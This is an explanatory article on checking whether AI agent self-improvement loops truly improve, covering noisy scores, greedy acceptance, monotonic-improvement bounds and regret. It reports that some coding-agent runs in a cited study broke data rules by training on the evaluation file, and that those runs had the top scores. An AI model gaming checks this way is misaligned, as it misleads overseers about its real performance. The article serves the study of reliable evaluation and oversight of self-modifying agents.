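# Checking whether an AI agent loop is improving: acceptance tests, score trends, monotonic improvement and regret

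## Agent loops, noisy scores and four meanings of improvement

In an agent loop, an AI agent repeatedly proposes a revision, an evaluator scores it, and a rule determines whether to keep the revision and whether to continue. The agent is a language model and the software that supplies its instructions, calls tools and runs code. Developers use these loops to improve programs, tune machine-learning models and, increasingly, rewrite the agent's own instructions. Rising scores don't by themselves show that a loop is improving, because the scores are estimates, often rough ones, and because "improving" can mean at least four things, and a loop can improve in one sense but not another.

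### The parts of a loop

The proposer is usually a language model that has read what went wrong in earlier rounds. It generates a candidate, a revision that would replace the incumbent, which is the version the loop currently keeps. The evaluator scores the candidate, and may be a test suite, a benchmark, a second language model acting as judge, or a measurement such as running time. The acceptance rule determines whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. The stopping rule ends the run after a fixed number of rounds, when the budget runs out, or when the scores level off.

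Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) call the acceptance rule a gate in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) calls it an acceptor and argues that researchers have put nearly all their effort into proposers rather than acceptors. In practice, the rule is almost always greedy acceptance, which keeps any candidate whose measured score is higher than the incumbent's.

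Loops come in two common forms. In one, the agent revises a single output. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a working program that trains a model to predict late flights. Each agent could run up to 40 experiments, checking its versions against 100,000 labelled flights, and then submitted one file. In the other form, the agent revises itself, or at least its own text and code. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model's parameters plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They distinguish both from the temporary state that builds up during a task and disappears afterwards. An edit to the scaffold stays in force for every later task. The literature often fails to distinguish the two forms of loop. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen,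 Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found terms like "self-refine" and "self-evolve" used for very different ambitions.

Scoring a finished file again gives nearly the same result. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka re-ran delivered programs, the AUC (the chance that the model ranks a late flight above a punctual one) changed by about 0.0002. But scores from fresh runs of the same agent on the same job had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, some fifty times as large. An instruction file can be scored only by having an agent work under it, so every evaluation in a loop that edits instructions includes this run-to-run randomness.

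Many software repositories now include a file, often named AGENTS.md, with instructions for coding agents on how to build the project and which conventions to follow. Suppose an agent changes one line of this file per round, tries the new file on 40 programming tasks, and keeps the change if more tasks pass. The edits may not help. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that such files do not generally raise the share of tasks that agents complete, and that they add more than 20% to the cost on average.

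### The true score and the measured score

To say whether an edit helped, one has to fix what the score is supposed to estimate. Gao and colleagues define the true score of a version θ as an average over everything that could vary:

J(θ) = E[ u(θ, X, Ω) ]

Here X is a task drawn from the population of tasks that matter, Ω is the randomness in the agent's run, and u is the score on that task, between 0 and 1. If u is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, J is the probability that the agent, working under instruction file θ, solves a task it has not seen. Nobody can observe J, so the evaluator gives a measured score, which is the average of u over the n tasks it happened to use.

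The definition leaves open the population of tasks and the outcome that u records, and these choices can determine the answer. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study in which carefully written AGENTS.md files cut running time by 28.6% and output tokens by 16.6% on small, focused code changes. Gloaguen found higher costs with different files and tasks. Both results can be right because each estimates a different J.

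The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true score, J. If a version of the coding agent has a true score of 0.60 and each task is pass-or-fail, its score on a single task has variance 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The average over 40 independently drawn tasks has variance 0.24 / 40 = 0.006, and the standard error is the square root of that, about 0.077. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the general formula for pass-or-fail scores, √(p(1−p)/n), and the usual 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either side. For the coding agent, that interval runs from 0.45 to 0.75.

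The agent is expected to pass 24 of the 40 tasks, but passing 21 or 27 would be ordinary. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes 160 tasks, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 2,400.

When a loop compares two such scores, both are uncertain. Suppose an edit to the file has no effect, and the loop scores the old and new files on separate draws of 40 tasks. The new file will score higher about 45% of the time, and greedy acceptance would then keep it. It will score lower about 45% of the time and tie in the rest. Scoring both files on the same tasks usually makes the comparison less noisy, and is the starting point for acceptance tests.

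The formula also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. Forty bugs from four repositories carry less information than forty bugs from forty repositories, because an agent that misunderstands one project tends to fail on all of that project's bugs. Miller found that allowing for this kind of grouping made the standard error about three times as large on a reading benchmark where many questions share a passage.

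Gao and colleagues report a case very close to the running example. Their coding agent wrote programs for problems from APPS, a programming benchmark, under a short set of workflow instructions. In round 17 the proposer changed one instruction so that the agent would stop once it judged that its program would pass the first example in the problem statement, rather than at the first program in a readable format. On 40 validation tasks, the average share of test cases passed rose from 60.50% to 64.50%, with four tasks better, two worse and 34 unchanged, so greedy acceptance kept the edit. On 300 held-out tasks, which the loop never used, the edit lowered the score from 75.07% to 67.00%. One of the new failures was on a problem that asks for the smallest and largest number of days off in a Martian year of n days. The new version counted only whole weeks when working out the largest, which gives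 the right answer for the first example, 14 days, but the wrong one for the second, 2 days.

The rise of 4 points is about half a standard error at this sample size. The fall of 8 points on 300 tasks is more than two standard errors of the difference, even if we cautiously assume that the two sets of results are unrelated. Gao and colleagues picked this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often greedy acceptance goes this wrong.

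### Where noise comes from, and what bias is

Noise is error that changes from one measurement to the next and averages out to zero. The coding agent's score has three sources of noise.

One source of noise is the choice of tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this data noise and shows that it exists even for an agent with no randomness. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. A different set of 100 equally good questions would typically shift either count by about 5, so the lead of 2 is very weak evidence that the second model is better. Data noise may also explain why the unchanged incumbent in the Martian case scored 60.50% on one set of tasks and 75.07% on another.

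Another is the randomness in the agent's own runs, which Wang calls prediction noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured it by running coding agents ten times in each of twelve set-ups on the same 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the set-ups. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory makes it always choose its most likely next word, did not remove the variation. The standard deviation still exceeded 1.5 points in some set-ups, because the software that runs the model is not perfectly repeatable and small early differences grow into different solutions. If tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 5 points on 40 tasks.

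Total variance is the sum of data variance and prediction variance. Running the same 40 tasks several times and averaging the scores shrinks only the prediction variance. Miller works through a case in which the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two runs per task cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds. With 40 tasks, the standard error is 0.079 with one run per task and 0.056 with four. Getting it below 0.046 requires more tasks.

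When a language model marks the answers, it is the remaining source of noise, because it may pass an answer today and fail the same answer tomorrow. This noise can also bias the scores. Suppose the model gives the wrong verdict on one answer in ten, at random. A version with a true score of 0.60 then averages 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.58, and one with a true score of 0.70 averages 0.66. The better version still scores higher on average, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, and repeating the test doesn't restore it.

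Bias is error that does not average out. The late-flight experiment separates it from noise unusually well. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored each delivered model on a million flights from 2006 that no agent had seen. The standard error was near 0.0005, while runs differed by 0.01 to 0.04, so the scores were excellent measurements of performance in 2006. The same models' gain over the starting program was only a third as large on a million flights from 2007. For a user who cares about next year's flights, most of the measured gain was bias, and testing on more flights from 2006 would not have revealed it.

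Scoring bias harms a loop mainly when it raises some versions' scores more than others, because a bias that is equal for every version cancels when the loop compares two of them. In the main replication study, 10 of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, either by training on the labelled evaluation file or by computing features from the batch they were scoring. Those ten included the seven highest scores, so choosing the top-scoring run would have selected one that broke the rules.

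### Four things "it is improving" can mean

Write J₀ for the true score of the starting version and Jₜ for that of the version in use after round t. Someone who says that a loop is improving may be claiming any of these:

1. This version beats the last one: Jₜ > Jₜ₋₁.
2. The current version beats the first: Jₜ > J₀.
3. The version the loop finally returns is close to the best available.
4. Total performance over the run, the sum of all the Jₜ, is close to the best achievable.

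An invented run of the coding agent shows how the four meanings of improvement differ. The loop makes four edits to the instruction file. With each new file, the agent passes more of the 40 tasks than it did with the previous one, so greedy acceptance keeps all four edits, but the true scores do not follow the same pattern.

| Version of the file | Tasks passed, of 40 | Measured score | True score J | Beats the last? | Beats the first? |
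|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 24 | 0.600 | 0.60 | | |
| 1 | 25 | 0.625 | 0.50 | no | no |
| 2 | 26 | 0.650 | 0.55 | yes | no |
| 3 | 28 | 0.700 | 0.75 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 29 | 0.725 | 0.70 | no | yes |

No measurement in the table is off by more than 1.6 standard errors. A run like this takes some luck, but less than one might think, because greedy acceptance keeps the candidates whose measurement errors raise their scores.

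After round 2, the file is better than the previous version but still worse than the one the agent started with. After round 4, it is worse than the previous version but better than the starting one. Monotonic improvement, a guarantee that no step lowers J, fails twice in this run even though the agent ends up 10 points better than it began. Whether the final result is close to the best available depends on which version the loop returns. Version 3 is the best file it found, but version 4 is the latest and has the highest measured score, so most loops would return version 4, which is 5 points worse.

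To measure total performance, suppose the agent handles 100 real bug reports with each of the four new files. On average, it would fix 50 + 55 + 75 + 70 = 250 of them. It would have fixed 240 with the original file throughout, and 300 with version 3, the best file, throughout. The run therefore produced 10 more fixes than the original file would have and 50 fewer than the best. That shortfall of 50 is called regret, and cumulative guarantees limit how large it can grow.

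Which claim matters depends mostly on whether the intermediate versions are used. Nobody uses the thirty-nine discarded drafts of a flight-delay program, so a loop that revises one output can have bad rounds as long as it returns a good file at the end. But when an agent does real work while rewriting its own instructions, every bad round makes that work worse.

Gao and colleagues measured this divergence in a stress test. Their agent answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the loop used the same 20 questions to suggest edits and to validate them. Averaged over five runs, the gain on those questions reached 24.44 points. On 100 test questions per run, the gain peaked at 5.06 points after round 1 and had fallen to −2.15 by round 10. With so few test questions, the final figure could be chance, so the agent may have ended no worse than it started. But the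 agent did best on the test questions after round 1, and the validation score, still far above its starting level, gave no reason to return to that version.

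## Monotonic improvement: what a guarantee for every step requires

A loop has monotonic improvement if no step lowers the true score:

Jₜ₊₁ ≥ Jₜ for every round t.

A step that changes nothing satisfies this definition. The definition concerns J, so a chart of measured scores that never dips doesn't show that the loop meets it. Under greedy acceptance, a loop that stores each incumbent's score and keeps only candidates that beat it will always produce such a chart, even if J falls.

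Since evaluators work from samples, most guarantees hold only with some probability. A guarantee may give each step a 95% chance of not lowering J or, more strongly, give the whole run a 95% chance of containing no step that lowers J. If errors at different steps were independent, a run of twenty steps that each had a 95% chance of not lowering J would have only a 36% chance of containing no step that lowers it.

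### A proof before every rewrite

The strictest version relies on proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program itself, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life. The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now has higher expected utility than leaving the program alone. When it finds both, the machine executes the rewrite, which may replace the searcher too. A relaxed version requires only a proof that the rewrite will not make things worse.

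"Leaving the program alone" includes continuing to search, and so includes any better rewrite that the searcher would find later. Schmidhuber therefore concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial searcher. But the guarantee applies to expected utility over the machine's remaining lifetime, not to its performance in the next round. In one of his examples, a machine with 100 years left spends 10 of them building faster hardware. Its output could drop during those 10 years without violating the guarantee.

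Some of these proofs are easy. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of a subroutine, which is almost certainly worth the short time it takes to install. It is much harder to prove that a new line in a coding agent's AGENTS.md file raises J. The axioms would have to imply how a language model will respond to that line on tasks that nobody has written yet. In principle, the model's weights determine how it responds to a given task, but nobody has a practical way to derive the response from them, and no axioms describe future tasks.

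Even with more computing power, the machine would have to ignore some real improvements, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts this, and adds that a realistic machine also misses improvements whose proofs are too long for its time and memory. He argues that humans can't do much with an unprovable improvement either. That argument is hard to accept for agent loops, where developers routinely make changes because a test supports them.

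### Bounding the damage from a small step

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, replaces the proof with a bound. In each state s, the agent picks an action a with probabilities given by its policy π, then receives a reward and moves to a new state. For the coding agent, a state is the repository plus everything that has happened so far in the run, and an action is the next command. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight, so roughly 1/(1−γ) steps count. The policy's expected score, η(π), corresponds to J.

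The advantage A(s, a) is the expected benefit of taking action a in state s and then going back to π, compared with following π throughout. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, use it to compare an old policy π with a new one π′, in what is now called the performance difference lemma:

η(π′) − η(π) = E[ A(s, a) ] / (1−γ)

The average is over the states that the new policy visits and the actions it takes there. The equality is exact, so a positive average means a better policy. But nobody has data on the new policy's states until it has run. Suppose a candidate runs the test suite after every edit and therefore often faces a long log of failing tests. If it handles such logs badly, the old runs will contain little evidence of it, because the incumbent seldom faced them.

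Kakade and Langford's remedy, conservative policy iteration, is to change the policy only slightly. *Safe Policy Iteration* gives the reason: value estimates from one policy predict another's performance well when both lead to similar states. The update is a blend,

π_new = (1−α)π + απ′,

so the agent follows the proposed policy with probability α at each step and the old one otherwise. Let 𝔸 be the average advantage of the proposed actions over the states that the *old* policy visits, which old runs can estimate. Let ε be the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the proposed policy has in any single state. Then

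η(π_new) − η(π) ≥ (α/(1−γ)) · [ 𝔸 − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1−α)) ].

The term with ε is a penalty for the shift in states, and it shrinks as α does. If 𝔸 is positive, a small enough α makes the right-hand side positive. Replacing the policy outright sets α = 1, and the penalty can then exceed the gain.

If R is the largest possible reward per step, choosing α = (1−γ)𝔸/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/(8R). With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and 𝔸 = 0.1, α is 0.0025, so the agent follows the new policy in one action out of 400. The guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

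The complete algorithm estimates 𝔸 from fresh runs before each update and stops once the estimate is too small to trust. With probability at least 1−δ, every update in the run raises the score. This is the stronger kind of guarantee because it covers the whole run. It requires bounded rewards, accurate estimates of 𝔸 and the ability to restart the agent from a chosen spread of states. The guarantee applies to the average score over those restart states, which are deliberately more varied than the states where real use begins. Kakade and Langford conclude that, in general, it isn't possible for every update to also improve the score that matters in use.

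Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result from blends to any new policy. They measure the size of a step by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action. If α is now the largest such distance in any state, then

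η(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − (4εγ/(1−γ)²) · α².

L is the predicted score, which is the old score plus the new policy's advantages, summed over the states that the old policy visits. ε is the largest advantage, in absolute value, of any action in any state. Schulman and colleagues also give a version of the penalty that replaces α² with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ.

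Monotonic improvement follows from this inequality. For the old policy, α is 0 and L is the policy's true score, so the right-hand side equals that score. The maximum of the right-hand side is therefore at least that score. A new policy that reaches this maximum has a true score at least as high as the right-hand side, and so at least as high as the old policy's.

The bound can guarantee improvement only for very small changes to the policy. Moving a share α of the probability in every state raises the predicted score by at most 2αε/(1−γ), which can exceed the penalty only if α is below (1−γ)/(2γ). This limit is about 0.056 for γ = 0.9 and about 0.005 for γ = 0.99, where about a hundred steps count.

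The proof also assumes exact advantages and a maximum over all states, neither of which is available in a large problem. Schulman and colleagues' practical algorithm therefore drops the penalty, caps the average KL divergence over visited states and estimates advantages from samples. They say only that it "tends to give monotonic improvement". *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) showed that the average cap limits how far performance can fall in one step. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), no version of conservative policy iteration had kept its per-step guarantee when an approximation, such as a neural network, replaced exact values.

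### Testing a new policy on old records

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) tested conservative policy iteration on a grid of sixteen squares, where it needed more runs than the paper's plots covered to make a single change. The paper's own method checks whether recorded runs contain enough evidence for a new policy. The user picks a baseline score and an error probability δ. The algorithm returns either a new policy, with at most a δ chance that its true score is below the baseline, or "No Solution Found".

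It works as follows:

1. Use one fifth of the recorded runs to search for a single candidate.
2. For each run in the other four fifths, multiply the recorded return by a weight: how many times likelier the candidate was than the old policy to take those actions.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's score from the weighted returns.
4. Return the candidate only if that bound reaches the baseline.

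The split matters because testing two candidates on the same data could raise the error probability to 2δ. The method also requires the probability that the old policy assigned to each recorded action, limits on the possible returns, and an environment that will behave as it did during the recorded runs. The weights can be very large. If the candidate is twice as likely as the old policy to take each of a run's ten actions, that run gets a weight of 1,024.

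Thomas and colleagues tried three ways of computing the bound. With the most conservative, which adds no assumptions about the distribution of returns, they found an improvement after 900 runs on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A better search for the candidate policy cut that to 400. With the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, they needed as few as 50 runs when they applied the method repeatedly, but its error rate is only approximate. Still, with all three bounds, fewer than 0.6% of the policies that passed were worse than the baseline, compared with the 5% allowed.

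This doesn't yet guarantee monotonic improvement, because the baseline in the experiments stayed fixed at the starting policy's estimated score, so a later version could be worse than its predecessor and still pass. A user who wants each version to improve on the last has to raise the baseline every time. The risk of accepting a bad policy also accumulates over rounds. The original paper put the chance of at least one bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. With δ at 0.05, the bound reaches 100% after twenty rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

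### From policies to prompts and code

A language model working under an instruction file is formally a policy, because the file and the state together determine the probability of each command. The performance difference lemma therefore applies to it, but getting a useful bound is difficult.

Edits to text and code can't be made arbitrarily small. If an edit adds the line "run the tests before changing any file", the first command of almost every run will change, and the total variation distance between the old and new policies in that state will be close to 1. The trust-region bound guarantees improvement only below a threshold distance, which is at most 0.056. The length of an edit doesn't predict its effect either. In the Martian-year case, changing one instruction lowered the coding agent's score on held-out tasks by 8 points.

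The theory fits training a model's weights more closely than editing a prompt, because training software can take a smaller step and calculate the divergence from the model's output probabilities. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states the bound for weight training with a penalty for the largest KL divergence on any prompt, though the algorithm itself constrains an average. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) restates the bound for language-model agents, with the same condition that improvement follows only while the policy's deviation stays under control. Someone editing a prompt has no obvious way to control that deviation. They often can't calculate it either, because many agents are black boxes that don't reveal the model's probabilities, as Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Review, Refine,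 Repeat*. Thomas and colleagues' method also needs those probabilities to calculate its weights.

A developer could imitate the blended update by choosing between the old and new files at random before every command, but using the new file for one command in 400 would make progress very slow. Sending 5% of whole tasks to the new file is more practical, but the true score is then 0.95 × J_old + 0.05 × J_new. If the new file is worse, a small trial limits the harm but can't turn the edit into an improvement.

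Agent loops don't need much of this machinery. The bounds predict a new policy's score from the old policy's runs, but an agent loop normally runs the candidate itself. The candidate then visits its own states, so no penalty for a shift is needed. Sampling error remains, as does the gap between the evaluator's tasks and the tasks of real use, which is the same as the gap between Kakade and Langford's restart states and real starting states. This argument is based on the structure of the theory. Only measurements of how far typical prompt edits shift an agent's action probabilities could show how often the bounds would fail in practice.

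### Keeping the better version under a perfect evaluator

If the evaluator were perfect, monotonic improvement would take almost no theory. Chakraborty and colleagues give the argument for a loop that revises a single output. Their agent sees its best and worst attempts so far and writes another, and the loop keeps whichever of the new attempt and the previous best has the higher score. The argument has four steps:

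1. Measure the quality of a response by the probability that an ideal agent would give it.
2. Assume that whenever the evaluator scores one response above another, the first really has the higher quality.
3. Replace the incumbent only when the candidate's score is higher.
4. Each replacement then raises quality, and each rejection leaves it unchanged, so quality never falls.

This argument doesn't depend on the proposer, which could generate text at random. The scores don't have to be accurate either. The argument uses only their order, so an evaluator that halved every score would work just as well.

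The second step fails when scores are noisy. If a candidate with a true score of 0.58 and an incumbent with a true score of 0.60 are tested on separate draws of 40 tasks, the candidate scores higher about 38% of the time, so a loop that tests many slightly harmful candidates will accept many of them. Gao and colleagues found that, on average across three benchmarks and two models, 45.59% of the updates a greedy rule accepted were inferior.

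Evaluator bias breaks the same step, and adding more tasks doesn't fix it. If an evaluator adds 0.05 to the score of any program with long comments, a heavily commented candidate with a true score of 0.57 will look better than a plain incumbent at 0.60. With 40 tasks the loop may still reject the candidate by luck, but with 40,000 it will almost certainly accept it.

Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments are loosely consistent with this. In one task, a model turned a hand-drawn sketch into a web page, and an evaluator compared the page's layout with that of a reference page. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the average layout score was 24.78 after two attempts, 25.97 after four and 26.75 after six. Some rise was likely because the method selects on layout, but text and image similarity, which it didn't use for selection, also rose. A rival method, in which the model judged its own drafts, had layout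 scores of 19.51, 19.97 and 19.89. The two methods also give the model different feedback, so this comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect. More directly, when Chakraborty and colleagues added noise to the scores, their method's lead over choosing the best of several independent attempts shrank.

A record of accepted steps can look like monotonic improvement even when some of the steps may not have helped. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a language model wrote edits to its own weights, and the loop merged an edit only if the edited model outscored the previous one on a hidden set of questions. The accepted edits gained 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points on that set, for a total of 2.50. Every gain is positive because the loop discarded edits that didn't raise the score. On a separate test set, the final model scored 1.45 points higher than the original. That suggests overall progress,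 but comparing the first and last models can't show that each edit helped, least of all the one that gained 0.10.

### What perfect measurement leaves open

Even when J can be observed directly, monotonic improvement is a weak requirement in some ways, because a loop can satisfy it by rejecting every candidate. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the fully general setting, no procedure that always finishes can guarantee both that it never accepts a change that isn't an improvement and that it never misses an available improvement. The proof uses agents built to refer to the procedure that judges them, so it doesn't show how often a rule will go wrong on ordinary edits. But it does mean that a guarantee of never getting worse is not very informative without some account of the missed gains, which regret measures.

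A loop can also get stuck at a local optimum. Suppose one edit tells the coding agent to write a test before each fix, and another adds a script that runs tests in isolation. The first alone lowers J from 0.60 to 0.56, because the agent wastes time on tests it can't run reliably. The second alone lowers it to 0.59, because nothing uses the script. Together they raise it to 0.72. A loop that considers one edit at a time will reject both and stay at 0.60, even if it measures J perfectly. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes a similar script, which an agent writes in one round and later reuses to check patches it previously couldn't. Some systems get past these drops by keeping an archive of worse versions to build on.

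*Audit the Scaffold* also proves that monotonic gains have to run out. Because the score can't exceed 1, the expected gains over an endless run add up to at most 1 minus the starting score. An agent that starts at 0.60 can gain a full percentage point at most 40 times. The curve must eventually flatten, but it may flatten at 0.65 or at 0.95.

Finally, J is an average, and an average can rise while some tasks get worse. Suppose the coding agent handles 100 jobs a month, and an edit changes its chances of success like this:

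| Kind of job | Jobs | Success rate before | Success rate after | Expected successes before | Expected successes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 36 | 42 |
| New features | 30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 18 | 18 |
| Database migrations | 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 6 | 2 |
| All jobs | 100 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 60 | 62 |

The true score rises by 2 points, so a perfect evaluator would accept the step as an improvement. But the agent now fails at four out of five migrations, and a team with more than one migration for every four bug fixes would be worse off with the edit.

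The reinforcement-learning guarantees allow the same thing. Exact policy iteration, which is feasible when a computer can store a value for every state, never produces a policy that does worse in any state. Schulman and colleagues note that when the values are approximate, it is usually unavoidable that the new policy will do worse in some states, and their bound applies only to the total.

Comparing the two versions task by task reveals these losses. *SAGE* (2026) tests an agent on the same tasks with the old and new versions of its skill document, and uses an acceptance rule that gives extra weight to regressions, tasks that the old version solved and the new one fails. Compared with a rule based only on the average, this rule lowered the regression rate in 19 of 20 settings, in one case from 36.5% to 0%. However, it keeps only a subset of the edits that the simpler rule would keep, so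 some of the drop may come from changing less, since a rule that rejected every edit would also have a regression rate of 0%.

Regression counts are also noisy. If an agent solves each of 40 tasks with probability 0.60, about ten tasks will go from pass to fail between two independent runs of the same version. Results on real tasks are usually more predictable, because an agent solves many of them almost always or almost never. But rejecting an edit whenever a task regresses would still discard good edits unless each task were run several times.

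*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) instead allows up to a fixed number of regressions and also requires a net gain on a held-out set. Five rival methods given the same acceptance rule all improved on tasks like those in the held-out set, but none improved on tasks of a different kind.

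## Regret: guarantees over the whole run

A loop that rejects every candidate never gets worse, however much better it could have become. Regret measures the performance that a run missed. It compares the run with a stated alternative, called the comparator. The simplest comparator is the best version in some set, used from the first round to the last. If that version has true score J*, and Jₜ is the true score of the version in use in round t, then after T rounds:

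- cumulative regret is R_T = (J* − J₁) + (J* − J₂) + … + (J* − J_T)
- average regret is R_T / T
- simple regret is J* − J_out, where J_out is the true score of the version that the loop finally returns

In the invented run with four edits, J* is version 3's score of 0.75, and the four new versions fall short of it by 0.25, 0.20, 0 and 0.05. Cumulative regret is 0.50 and average regret is 0.125. A loop that returns version 4 has a simple regret of 0.05. At 100 bug reports per version, the cumulative regret means 50 fewer fixes than if every version had matched version 3.

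Simple regret suits a loop that revises one output, and it can be zero even when cumulative regret is large. Low cumulative regret still helps with the final choice, because if the loop returns the version from a randomly chosen round, its expected simple regret equals its average regret per round.

Under most regret guarantees, cumulative regret R_T is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so average regret R_T / T tends to zero. For example, if R_T = 2√T, cumulative regret is 20 after 100 rounds and 200 after 10,000, but average regret falls from 0.20 to 0.02. If instead R_T = 0.1 × T, average regret stays at 0.1 however long the loop runs.

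### How a bandit algorithm keeps regret low

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the one it picks. A coding agent with several instruction files faces this problem if it chooses one file to follow for each task.

Always using the file with the best record so far doesn't work. Suppose two files have true scores of 0.60 and 0.50, and the loop tries each on one task. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, the better file fails and the worse one passes. The better file then has a record of 0%, while the worse file's record will always be above 0%. The loop will therefore use the worse file forever and lose 0.10 per round on average.

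Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees*, build on a standard algorithm called EXP3, which avoids this trap by choosing at random. It works with losses, which here are 1 minus the score:

1. Give each of the K files a weight of 1.
2. Pick a file with probability proportional to its weight, use it for the next task and record the loss.
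3. Divide that loss by the probability of picking the file. This is the file's estimated loss for the round. The other files' estimates are 0.
4. Multiply the file's weight by e^(−η × estimated loss), where η is a small learning rate, and return to step 2.

The division in step 3 makes up for the rounds in which the algorithm picks another file. If a file has a one-in-four chance of selection, the algorithm records four times its loss when it picks the file and zero otherwise, so the estimate is right on average. With four files and η = 0.026, a failure on the first task lowers a file's chance of selection from 25% to 23.1%. The chance never reaches zero, so a good file can recover from bad luck, but the algorithm also keeps trying bad files.

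The proof of the bound follows the total weight of all the files. The algorithm's losses shrink this total, but it can't fall below the weight of the best file, which shrinks only with that file's own losses. The algorithm's losses therefore can't get far ahead of the best file's, and

E[R_T] ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKT/2.

A small η makes the first term large because the algorithm learns slowly, while a large η makes the second term large because it overreacts to noisy estimates. The best choice of η gives a regret bound of √(2KT ln K). With four files, that is about 105 after 1,000 rounds, or 0.105 per round, and about 1,053 after 100,000 rounds, or 0.011 per round. These figures are upper limits on the regret averaged over many runs, so a single run can exceed them.

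No algorithm can entirely avoid regret from exploring, because it has to try worse options to find the best one. Li and colleagues consider K options that are identical except that one, chosen at random, is slightly better. They prove that, for a suitably chosen small difference, any learner's expected regret over T rounds is at least √(KT)/32 when T ≥ K.

### Why neither guarantee implies the other

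A loop can improve monotonically and still have high regret. Suppose its true score starts at 0.50, climbs to 0.60 and stays there, although a version with a true score of 0.90 is available. No step lowers the true score, but every round falls at least 0.30 short of that version. The loop's average regret therefore never drops below 0.30, and it loses at least 300 points of reward every 1,000 rounds.

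A loop can also have low regret without monotonic improvement. Suppose it starts with the 0.90 version but tries a 0.50 alternative in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, returning to the 0.90 version after each try. There are 31 square numbers up to 1,000, so in 1,000 rounds the true score drops by 0.40 31 times, and the loop loses 12.4 points, or 0.0124 per round. After a million rounds, the score has dropped 1,000 times and the loop has lost 400 points, or 0.0004 per round. The drops never stop, but they become so rare that the average loss per round tends to zero.

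Low regret limits how often a loop can do badly. If no version in use beats the comparator, at most R_T/ε rounds can fall short of it by ε or more. In the second loop, the limit is 12.4/0.40 = 31 rounds. The limit is much looser for EXP3. With four files and 1,000 rounds, its regret bound of 105 would allow an average of 525 rounds that each fall short by 0.20.

A team that can retry a failed bug fix would much prefer the second loop. If one bad round could delete a customer's data, the team might prefer the first, or a bandit algorithm that keeps performance above a set minimum while it explores.

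### Choosing the comparator

A regret figure means little without its comparator. In the run with four edits, regret is 50 fixes against the best version and −10 against the starting version.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves a guarantee of improvement over the starting agent. Each adopted update has a guaranteed minimum gain, calculated before adoption. With a stated probability for the whole run, the final agent beats the first by at least the sum of those gains, even if later steps depend on earlier ones. This helps prevent people from believing a loop has improved when it hasn't, but the loop stuck at 0.60 can also satisfy the guarantee, with a single guaranteed gain of up to 0.10.

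When the set of versions is fixed, the best version in it is a natural comparator, so the guarantee is only as strong as that version is good. If the set contains only the original AGENTS.md file and a copy with one typo corrected, almost any loop will have low regret.

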